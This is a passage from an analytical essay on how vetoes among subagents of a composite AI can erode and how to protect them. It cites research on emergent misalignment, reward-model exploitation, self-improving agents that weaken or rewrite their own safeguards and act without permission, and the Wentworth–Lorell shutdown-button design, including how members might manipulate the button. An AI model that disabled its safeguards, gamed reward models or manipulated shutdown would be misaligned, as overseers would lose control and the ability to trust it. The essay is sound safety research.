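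Suppose the output can move by at most 0.04 units, and the helpful part gains 0.1 in weight, which moves the output 0.1 units in the helpful direction. If each unit of weight added to the hostile part ("Waluigi") moves the output back by half a unit, the hostile part has to gain at least 0.12 in weight to keep the movement within the limit, because 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.04.

The weights add up to 1, so the combined gain of 0.22 has to come from other parts, and the argument holds only if those parts are neutral. If they also pull toward helpfulness, taking weight from them can do the cancelling even if the hostile part doesn't grow. The general theorem allows for this, but its simplest version assumes that there is one hostile part and that no other part loses weight. The hostile part then can't gain weight, because the total would exceed 1.

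A second theorem shows that bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it makes a bad outcome less likely than reinforcing the helpful persona alone, when the model may change only by a small, fixed amount. The first method gives the trainer an extra direction in which to change the model. If a change of the permitted size reduces the bad outcome by 0.6 units in the directions already available and by 0.5 in an independent one, the best combination of the two, at the same size, reduces it by √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.78 units.

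These results are proofs about probability distributions. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and note that its parts need not correspond to any identifiable persona or circuit in a trained model.

### Personas found by experiment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found something like a persona inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained versions of the model further on 6,000 questions from a single field, such as health or car maintenance, paired with wrong answers. The resulting models misbehaved on unrelated subjects too. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

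To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into often interpretable features. One feature, which responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the bad behaviour. They propose that a model learns many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning amplifies those that make the wrong answers likely. On this account, a persona that fits narrow data gains influence over everything else the model does, much as weight shifts toward the better forecaster in Critch's theorem.

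This shift can begin before behaviour reveals it. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. It was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code brought a model trained on insecure code down to a misalignment score of 0.1%, so the original character had apparently lost influence without disappearing. (This doesn't test the theorem about suppressing an unwanted persona. For that, one would need to compare the repaired model with one that had received only good data and had changed by the same amount.)

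In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning on bad data also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature produced misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also shrink the range of characters a model can play. In a committee, this would correspond to losing members as well as changing how much influence each one has.

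These results are good evidence that training on one task can shift influence across many tasks, but not evidence about vetoes, since no persona in these models could block anything.

### When training favours a few experts

Influence also concentrates in mixture-of-experts models. These contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. Only the experts that process a word learn from it. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that an expert the router happens to select more often early on therefore improves faster, which makes the router more likely to select it again. Researchers call the result routing collapse. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers without a balancing mechanism usually end up using and training only a small subset of their experts.

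An expert that has lost out may recover slowly even if it would now do better than its rivals. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse why. Take two experts, and suppose the neglected one has probability *x* of receiving a word and would do better by a constant amount *a*. Under ordinary gradient training, *x* grows at the rate

2*a* · *x*²(1 − *x*)².

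The factor *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the probability the router gives the neglected expert, appears twice. When *x* is small, the expert hardly affects the result, so training barely changes the router's score for it, and a change in that score barely changes *x*. An expert that starts at 0.0001 therefore takes about 100 times as long to recover as one that starts at 0.01. Under other conditions that Xu and colleagues identify, it takes only about twice as long. They also prove, for a simplified model in which the experts keep learning, that no expert's probability falls to zero in the long run, though it can stay tiny for a long time.

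Engineers mainly use two remedies, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sets out. The older one adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. For *n* experts it is proportional to

*n* · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ),

where fᵢ is the share of words that expert *i* receives and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With eight experts, this equals 1 if all are used equally, 4 if two of them split the work and 8 if one does everything. A newer method, Loss-Free Balancing, gives each expert a bonus that counts only when the router selects experts. The bonus rises slightly if an expert received fewer words than average and falls if it received more.

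Both methods keep all the experts in use, but the penalty does nothing if it is too weak and interferes with the main task if it is too strong. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that the penalty also made the patterns the router uses to tell experts apart nearly three times as similar as they were under the bonus method. A committee that guaranteed every member an equal share of decisions might likewise keep all its members but lose the differences that made them useful.

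The analogy is limited because the experts all train toward the same goal and can't object to anything. But they do show that one member can take over through early luck, without bargaining or being the best forecaster.

### Reward models that make the same mistake

Some ensembles of reward models use a rule much closer to a veto. A reward model is a network that learns from human judgments to score a language model's answers. A language model trained against a single reward model tends to produce answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong. One defence is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores, so that one low score is enough to withhold the reward.

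Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested cautious rules of this kind in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. When they used the ensemble to pick the best of many sampled answers, the rules nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved results by up to 70%. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles helped, especially when their members had been through separate pretraining, the long first stage of training. But even those members shared some errors, which the language model still learned to exploit.

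If each of five reward models overrates a given bad answer 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five are wrong together about once in 3,000 cases. But if a shared flaw, such as a gap in the data they learned from, makes all five wrong once in 20 cases, the lowest score is too high at least that often, and adding a hundred more models with the same flaw won't help. A committee with vetoes has the same weakness whenever its members learned from the same data. The reward models can't trade their vetoes or change the rule, though, so this failure is separate from those in the earlier sections.

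### Debates that end in agreement

Members can also give up an objection because others disagree. In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates between models of different abilities and found that accuracy could fall as the debate went on, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often abandoned correct answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning.

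*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of the vote that usually follows it. On seven benchmarks, most of the improvement credited to debate came from majority voting alone. Choi, Zhu and Li also prove that in their model of debate, the expected value of an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round.

Conformity would weaken a veto committee. If three members each notice a dangerous proposal 70% of the time and judge independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If the second and third adopt the first member's opinion, the committee misses it 30% of the time, although every member still holds a veto. The models in these debates had the task of finding a correct answer and no conflicting interests, so a committee member that lost something by agreeing might hold out longer.

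### Committees that rewrite their own rules

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a direct test of a self-modifying veto committee. The study used six modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4. Each had its own standard for judging designs, such as simplicity, rigorous proof or low cost. The modules reviewed six designs for a protocol that lets computers agree even if some of them malfunction or cheat. All six designs met the basic requirements.

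| Rule | Designs accepted (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Any module can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule written by the modules | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |

Under the veto rule, modules concerned with proofs objected to the efficient designs, and modules concerned with efficiency objected to the carefully proved ones. The researchers then asked the modules to write their own rule. Their rule rejected any design that another matched or beat by every module's standard, and any that fell too far short of some module's favourite. The remaining designs needed enough support within a limited number of rounds. A module could still block a design, but only by naming a specific technical flaw that nobody had resolved to its satisfaction.

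Five of the six modules later voted to loosen some of the rule's settings. A change to the rule needed only four votes, so a single module with a concrete objection could stop a design but not a change to the rule that gave it this power. Barbera and Jackson's work suggests that such an arrangement tends not to last.

The researchers had told the modules to find a rule that accepted more designs than the veto did, no design would affect the modules, and each protocol ran only once. The result therefore doesn't show a committee choosing to give up its vetoes. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz claim only to have shown that a limited and supervised revision is feasible when outside checks can reject it and the earlier version remains available.

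Other experiments give language models wider powers over their group. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), teams of agents can edit their shared constitution and add or remove members. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents can propose to add, change or repeal rules in a simulated society. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents that share a fishery write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. The laws can fine an agent for overfishing, transfer its resources or expel it.

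Self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when scarcity was fatal. Unlike the six modules, these agents have something to lose, and a majority that can expel a member has the same power that Ada and Ben use against Cleo. But the agents start without vetoes, so the experiment tests whether a group can govern itself, not whether its members would preserve one another's right to object.

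### Self-improving agents that become less safe

Many recent agents improve themselves after deployment by storing lessons from past tasks, writing new tools or retraining on data they generated. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how this affects safety. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first. After three rounds of summarizing strategies from ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Only the notes the agent worked from had changed, not the model. Every model they tested that had trained on its own data also became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the models they followed over time.

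*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless experience. Adding examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse too often.

The measured size of the effect depends on how the test tasks are selected. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-improving personal assistants with otherwise identical ones that couldn't change. In the final task sequences, the self-improving agents failed 43.9% of safety tests and the fixed agents failed none, but those sequences were chosen to show this contrast. Across all the candidate tasks generated during the search, the self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is more informative, though it also comes from a search for failures. In one case, an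 agent took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request.

These systems keep updates that help with the task and give little or no weight to safeguards, as with the construction software that left out its shutdown button. Safeguards therefore weaken without any part of the system choosing to weaken them. Liu and Long (2026) found in *Masked Erosion* that agents can lose overlapping safeguards one after another without visible harm, and they mention an earlier system that disabled one of its own checks.

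An agent's written description of its values may not reveal how the agent has changed. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that models kept the same words for their core values through extensive self-modification. This is mildly reassuring, but the models could keep those words while adopting changes that did not detectably improve their behaviour. They also judged each change by a single test conversation, without allowing for random variation.

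Some self-improving systems have a gate that resembles a veto, because a new version must pass safety tests before it can run. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such gates using programs that check permission before they act. To save time, language models rewrote the programs to remember an earlier approval and check again only when a version number changed. This was safe until the researchers introduced a new way to withdraw permission that left the version number unchanged.

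The rewritten programs then acted without permission. In 22 of 48 runs, an unsafe program stayed in use through 100 rounds of editing even though the system had also stored a correct one. This happened because the system ranked stored programs by their old test scores. When the researchers updated the scores in a matched comparison, no unsafe program remained in use on the original tests, but three did on a separate set of tests.

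The gate could also fail when its tests were up to date. In 14 cases, the program in use and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Under a rule that kept the current program whenever no candidate passed, the unsafe program kept running each time. A member's veto likewise offers no protection when the current state is already unsafe. Returning to the original program, which was still correct, restored safety in all 14 cases.

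## Ways to protect a veto and what each costs

The researchers in that study could restore a safe program from outside. A committee that has to protect its own vetoes needs rules that survive learning, bargaining and rebuilding. Each rule requires the members to give up something they value, which gives them a reason to get around it.

### Limits on influence

A minimum influence weight stops a good forecaster from taking over completely. The strictest minimum, 50%, keeps the two owners' weights equal, so Alice and Bob each expect 20 from the cake instead of 27. A lower minimum can reduce or avoid this loss. The robot gives an owner the whole cake when that owner's weight is above 2/3. A minimum of 30% lets a weight reach 70%, which allows the bet, so each owner still expects 27.

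The minimum weight matters over many cakes. Without it, ten red cakes give Alice about 3.5 billion times Bob's weight, and Bob needs ten green ones to catch up. With it, one green cake raises Bob's weight from 30% to 70%, the most that Alice's minimum allows, and he gets that cake. But he still gets none of the ten red ones. A designer who wants Bob to get something every time must guarantee him a share of each cake instead of a minimum weight.

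The owners can also undo the rule by private agreement. If the robot always halves the cake, they can agree that whoever guessed the colour wrong will give their half to the other, and each expects 27 again.

Giving all the members the same beliefs removes the motive to bet. If Alice and Bob both thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them, which is less than an even split would give them. But shared beliefs also make a merger easier, because the members only have to agree on one fixed set of weights. Shared beliefs can make vetoes easier to trade too, since David and John can always find a lottery that suits both if they agree on the odds of each offer. Members that share a model of the world also share its mistakes, as the reward models in the ensembles did.

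### Vetoes that members can't sell

A ban on side deals would keep David and John from signing their contract. Each would lose the 0.25 that the contract was worth, so each could gain that much by evading the ban.

Members may be able to evade a ban on agreements without communicating, in which case an inspector who reads all their messages will find no agreement. Suppose the same offers keep coming. When John lets a mushroom pizza become anchovy, he loses 1 and David gains 2. When David lets anchovy become pepperoni, he loses 1 and John gains 2. If they take turns, and either would stop after a refusal, conceding is worthwhile for any member that values the next turn at least half as much as the present one.

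A designer could take the decision away from the members and have software veto a change automatically whenever it calculates that the change would lower any member's utility. The members could then get around the veto by combining several changes in one proposal. The chemical plant's new process and stricter inspections would pass together, since both members gain from the package. To prevent this, the software has to evaluate each change separately, which requires a rule for what counts as a single change.

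Another option is an absolute veto, where the safety member refuses any change that raises the risk of a leak, whatever the other members offer. But almost everything a chemical plant does raises that risk slightly, so the member would block nearly all of it. If it ignored increases below one in a million, 10,000 changes just under that limit could together raise the risk by almost one percentage point.

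Requiring unanimity for amendments would stop Ada and Ben from building a successor without Cleo, provided the committee has a sound definition of a successor. It would also make members hard to repair. If Cleo's utility function contains an error, Cleo has to consent to the correction, which counts as a loss under the uncorrected function.

### Procedures that members have reason to follow

All these rules restrain members that would rather do something else. Richard Ngo's alternative is to use procedures that each member does best by following, such as cut and choose. Economists call such procedures incentive compatible.

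Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is lemon. Alice values the chocolate half at 8 and the lemon half at 2, while Bob values each half at 5. If Alice cuts without knowing Bob's tastes, she can protect herself by making two pieces worth 5 each to her, one with five eighths of the chocolate and the other with the rest of the cake. Bob takes the second piece, which is worth 6.875 to him. Each can guarantee themselves at least half the cake's value, by their own standard, without trusting the other.

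But the even cut isn't always Alice's best move. If she knows that Bob likes both flavours equally, she can put a crumb of chocolate with the lemon and leave the rest as the other piece. Bob takes the lemon piece, worth slightly more than 5 to him, and Alice gets almost 8. Bob still gets what he was guaranteed, but whoever knows more has an advantage, and members of one system may know a great deal about each other. The procedure can also be wasteful. If Bob cuts and puts half of each flavour in each piece, both get 5, although separating the flavours would have given Alice 8 without leaving Bob worse off. The procedure also requires something that can be divided, and a decision about whether to build a successor usually can't be.

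Ngo prefers an auction for choosing among complex plans, since a plan may work only if one member controls all its steps. Members bid for the right to carry out their plans, and the winner receives the reward its plan earns. A member that bids 10 for a plan that earns 8 loses 2, which discourages members from exaggerating the value of their plans.

Members might still bid too little. The usual remedy is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. If a decision is worth 9 to Ada, 6 to Ben and 2 to Cleo, and all bid honestly, Ada wins and pays 6. Ada would still have paid 6 after bidding 7, and would have lost after bidding 5. The payment must go outside the committee, because if Ben and Cleo shared it, Ben could bid 8 just to make Ada pay more.

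An auction can also bring back the concentration of influence that a minimum weight is meant to prevent. A member that starts with 100 units and loses 2 on every plan has nothing left to bid after 50 plans. Giving every member a new budget each round would let it keep bidding, but then members would lose little by making bad forecasts. Ngo would use voting for disagreements about values, because no later observation shows whose values were right.

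### A parliament that votes by lottery

He has in mind the lottery voting system from Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament, which *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out in detail. Without bargaining, no delegate could gain by voting for anything but its favourite option, because a ballot matters only if the lottery draws it.

The lottery also encourages compromise. Suppose delegations with 60% and 40% of the votes want different options, each worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to the other side. Under the lottery, their expected values are 0.6 and 0.4, so both should switch to a compromise worth 0.8 to each. Under majority rule, the larger delegation would have no reason to compromise, because it could get 1 by voting for its own option.

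In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, and the largest delegation supports it. Linguine with clams is acceptable to two delegations that together hold half the seats. Newberry and Ord still expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry because, although it is few delegates' first choice, nobody strongly objects to it.

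Delegates with a serious objection therefore get some of the protection of a veto, but they can't be certain of blocking any option. An option with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning, however much it harms everyone else. Over 100 such votes, it has a 63% chance of winning at least once.

That is why the delegates only believe there is a lottery, while the option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord concede that delegates in a real parliament would eventually see through this, and members that learn would too. If a delegation with 60% of the votes wins twenty times in a row, the others have good reason to be suspicious, because a fair lottery would produce that run about once in 27,000 tries.

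A parliament that takes questions one at a time can end up with a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. Settling everything in one session avoids this problem, but that decision is too complex to offer much guidance. Newberry and Ord suggest relying on common sense about when to convene the parliament. A composite agent that settled everything at once would leave its members nothing to veto later.

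### Threats

Bargaining before a lottery invites threats. For example, the 40% delegation might announce that it will vote for an option worth −1 to the other side and 0 to itself unless it gets a better deal. The larger delegation would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if talks fail, so it should accept an offer worth 0.3, which it would have refused before. The smaller delegation would lose its own expected 0.4 by carrying out the threat, so the threat works only if the larger delegation believes it. Ngo acknowledges this weakness of bargaining and notes that delegates have a reason to start from extreme positions.

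*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) analyses the moral parliament using bargaining theory. In that theory, the terms of a deal usually depend on what each side would get if talks failed, so a delegation can gain by making failure worse for the others. Vetoes strengthen such threats because they let one member make talks fail alone.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes giving in only some of the time. Suppose two members must agree on how to divide 10 dollars or both get nothing, and one insists on 9. If 5 is the fair share, the other accepts with a probability just under 5/9, such as 55%. The demanding member then expects 4.95 dollars, less than the 5 it would get by asking for a fair share. The other member expects only 0.55, and both get nothing 45% of the time. The policy is worth having only if it deters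 most threats. One commenter doubts that it would, because a member making threats has as much incentive to commit to its demand regardless of the response as its target has to commit to a response.

### Remits, reorganization and old promises

Giving each subagent a clear remit reduces how many can hold up a given decision. This is Ngo's first suggestion in *Coalitional agency*, which refers to Robin Hanson's idea that organizations rot as the boundaries between their parts break down. Ngo worries that a composite agent invites this by letting many subagents weigh in on everything. If five subagents all review 100 decisions, they make 500 judgments. Separate remits reduce that to 100.

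The drawback is that decisions in one area affect others, as when Ada left Cleo's veto out of the construction software. One commenter on Ngo's essay suspects that subagents compete to find ways around boundaries when those boundaries weaken, and that asking the subagents for their views could lead to productive compromises.

Ngo's second suggestion is to reorganize the subagents periodically. He points out that they will find it hard to trust a reorganization imposed from above, and he wonders whether they could resolve inconsistencies locally instead. That might be safer for a small member, but local changes can add up. If Cleo accepts ten reorganizations and each removes 10% of its remaining remit, it ends with about 35% of what it had.

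Ngo's reason for keeping old promises is that successors may then keep one's own. Its strength depends on how much keeping one promise affects whether the next is kept. Suppose the present version loses 1 unit of value by keeping an old promise, and would gain 5 if its successor kept a promise made now. Keeping the old promise is then worthwhile if it raises the chance that the successor will keep the new one by more than 20 percentage points. This reason doesn't apply to a version that expects to be the last.

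Ngo doubts that the usual decision-theoretic argument can make these promises binding. According to that argument, an agent should keep its promise if the other party made the deal only because it predicted that the agent would do so. But an early version of an agent is usually too unsophisticated to predict what a far more capable successor will do. Ngo therefore looks to a norm of self-loyalty that many agents might converge on. This norm would protect a veto that the agent had promised to preserve, but it would also make members more willing to trade their vetoes away, because they could trust the other party to keep its side of the deal.

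### People outside the system

People can enforce a promise that the members would otherwise break. If Ada and Ben exclude Cleo, each gets 0.7 instead of 0.6. Suppose that people who discover the exclusion restore the old committee and leave Ada and Ben with 0. Ada and Ben then do worse on average by excluding Cleo if the chance of discovery exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Ngo observes that a subagent aligned with humans might gain influence because it could easily warn them about the others, even if it never did.

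This works only if people can check the warning. If they act on every warning, Cleo can threaten a false one to demand more than its share. If they ignore warnings they can't verify, Ada and Ben can get away with the exclusion by making it hard to understand. More capable members might also win over the enforcers. Ngo lists persuading humans to change the training process among the ways an AI could protect its goals. Even if the enforcers are right about what has happened, they can't stop it unless the system lets them.

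### A shutdown design with two vetoes

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) try to build such a system from two members with vetoes. They want an agent that obeys a shutdown button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and builds only machines that behave the same way. The indifference method that Soares and colleagues studied did not meet the last requirement.

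The agent acts once, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. One member, which can be called the working member, has a utility function u₁ for normal operation. The shutdown member has a utility function u₂ that rewards shutting down. They must agree on each action, and otherwise the agent takes a default action. They maximize

E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations] and E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

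The "do" comes from the theory of causation. It means each member calculates as if something outside the world had set the button, so nothing the agent does could have affected it. One member therefore acts as if it were certain the button is pressed, and the other as if it were certain the button is not pressed.

To see what the vetoes do in the case of the construction machines, suppose the default is to leave the site idle, which produces nothing and is slightly worse than an orderly shutdown.

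| First action | Value to the working member | Value to the shutdown member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the site idle (default) | 0 | −10 | Happens if either member vetoes |
| Build machines that obey the button | 99 | 0 | Both accept |
| Build machines that ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | The shutdown member vetoes |

For the second step, the members bet all their influence on whether someone presses the button. The working member agrees to follow the shutdown member's preferences if someone does, and the shutdown member agrees to follow the working member's if no one does. Each thinks it is giving up nothing, as in the cake bet between two people who are each completely certain of the colour. Once the button's state is known, the losing member has no influence left. The design relies on this concentration of influence, which other designs try to prevent, and its vetoes only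 have to last through the first step.

The members could still spoil it by first making deals to control the button, the danger that *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes. The reply in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* is that both members expect to lose nothing by betting on the button, so they will make that bet first. Any later deal would have to look good to them with that bet in place, and a deal to control the button would look worthless because neither thinks control is possible. One commenter pointed out that members with limited time to think might find a worse deal first and commit to it.

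Another commenter argued that the members would still manipulate the button, and gave an example with three equally likely scenarios. Someone presses the button in the first, nobody presses it in the second, and the AI gains control of it in the third. Both utilities are 0 in the first two scenarios, but in the third u₁ is 6 and u₂ is −6. If the members treated the button's state as ordinary evidence, both would prefer a plan to leave it unpressed in the third scenario. The working member would average the second and third scenarios and expect 3, while the shutdown member would consider only the first and expect 0. Under a plan to press it, they would expect 0 and −3. With the do-operation, each member averages all three scenarios whatever the plan, so they expect 2 and −2 either way and gain nothing by manipulating the button. The commenter conceded that he had assumed ordinary evidence.

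The working member's false certainty that nobody will press the button can make the agent lose money on bets. The working member would pay $99 for a ticket that pays $100 if nobody presses the button. If the true chance of a press is 10%, the agent loses $9 on average with each ticket, provided the shutdown member doesn't object to the expense. One commenter suggested adding a third member that only trades on accurate probabilities, but couldn't tell whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about this part of the argument, because bets with outsiders who have ordinary beliefs might create such an incentive.

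The vetoes also don't protect the shutdown button. The shutdown member is sure the button will be pressed whatever happens to it, so that member has no reason to veto removing the button. Wentworth and Lorell say the agent won't try to keep the button working and won't particularly care if its actions happen to kill the operators. Both members do want the button to be read accurately, because each expects the reading to favour it.

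The first new problem the proposal lists is the choice of default action. The default should be harmless, and doing nothing is the obvious choice, but if no other action is better for the shutdown member, it will veto everything. One critic thought finding a suitable default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. Another asked whether the shutdown member would block investments, such as an action that loses 1 unit now and gains 10 in every later period. A member sure of an imminent shutdown expects only the loss. The reply was that u₂ need not count those units at all. That is true, but someone then has to design u₂ with such cases in mind.

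Wentworth and Lorell would give the working member most of the bargaining power. A commenter objected that this makes little difference when both members have vetoes, because each can demand an equal share and threaten to block everything. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the members will negotiate rather than break out of the arrangement and act on their own. Critics observed that each member would gain by destroying the other before the button's state is known, and that the balance might fail if one became much more intelligent than the other.

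The design could fail if the agent runs for more than two steps, because its members might agree to build a successor that checks the button once, serves whichever member was right, and ignores the button from then on. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a separate shutdown member for each time at which someone could first press the button. The member for the second period would then veto this successor, because it expects a press that the successor would ignore.

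That solution multiplies the vetoes. Its proposers hope to extend it to other kinds of instruction, with one member for each sequence of instructions that people might give. Ten yes-or-no instructions already require 1,024 members. If each independently vetoed 1% of proposals, only about one proposal in 30,000 would survive. One critic made this point in general terms, and another replied that with many closely spaced shutdown times, members for neighbouring times would have nearly the same preferences. Their vetoes would mostly coincide, but members for very different instructions would still disagree.

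One comment on the proposal suggests replacing the members with a single agent that searches for good actions but can take only those that beat the default under every utility function. This removes any member that could trade away its veto or attack a rival, but it also leaves none to protect the shutdown member's interests if the search finds a loophole. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) also uses a single agent, whose lack of preference between lives of different lengths replaces the two members.

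### The measures compared

| Measure | One member dominates | Members trade vetoes | Committee merges | Successor excludes members | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum influence weight | Limits it, unless members bet privately | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Gains from betting |
| Shared beliefs | Removes the motive to bet | Often makes it easier | Makes it easier | Little effect | Shared mistakes |
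| Ban on side deals | Blocks private bets | Blocks only detectable deals | Blocks the contract | Helps if it covers voting blocs | Gains from trade |
| Veto with no price | Little effect | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it if the veto covers successors | Paralysis |
| Unanimity for amendments | Little effect | Little effect if all agree | Little effect if all agree | Prevents it, given a sound definition | Faulty members are hard to repair |
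| Cut and choose | Guarantees each a share | Works without vetoes | Gives less reason to merge | Little effect | Waste, and only for divisible things |
| Auction | Can speed it up | Sells control openly | Little effect | Lets the highest bidder build it | Poor forecasters lose their say |
| Random ballot | Gives minorities a chance | Invites threats | Little effect | One draw can cause it | Harmful options sometimes win |
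| Separate remits | Confines it to one area | Leaves fewer vetoes to trade | Little effect | Can hide it inside a remit | Harm across boundaries |
| Keeping old promises | Protects early influence | Makes it easier | Makes it easier | Prevents it if a promise covers successors | Old mistakes persist |
| Outside enforcement | Can reset the weights | Can cancel deals | Can block it | Can restore the old committee | Monitoring and false alarms |
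| Two-member shutdown design | Relies on it after the first step | Puts the bet on the button first | One member ends in control | Blocks successors that fail either member | Bad bets from false certainty |
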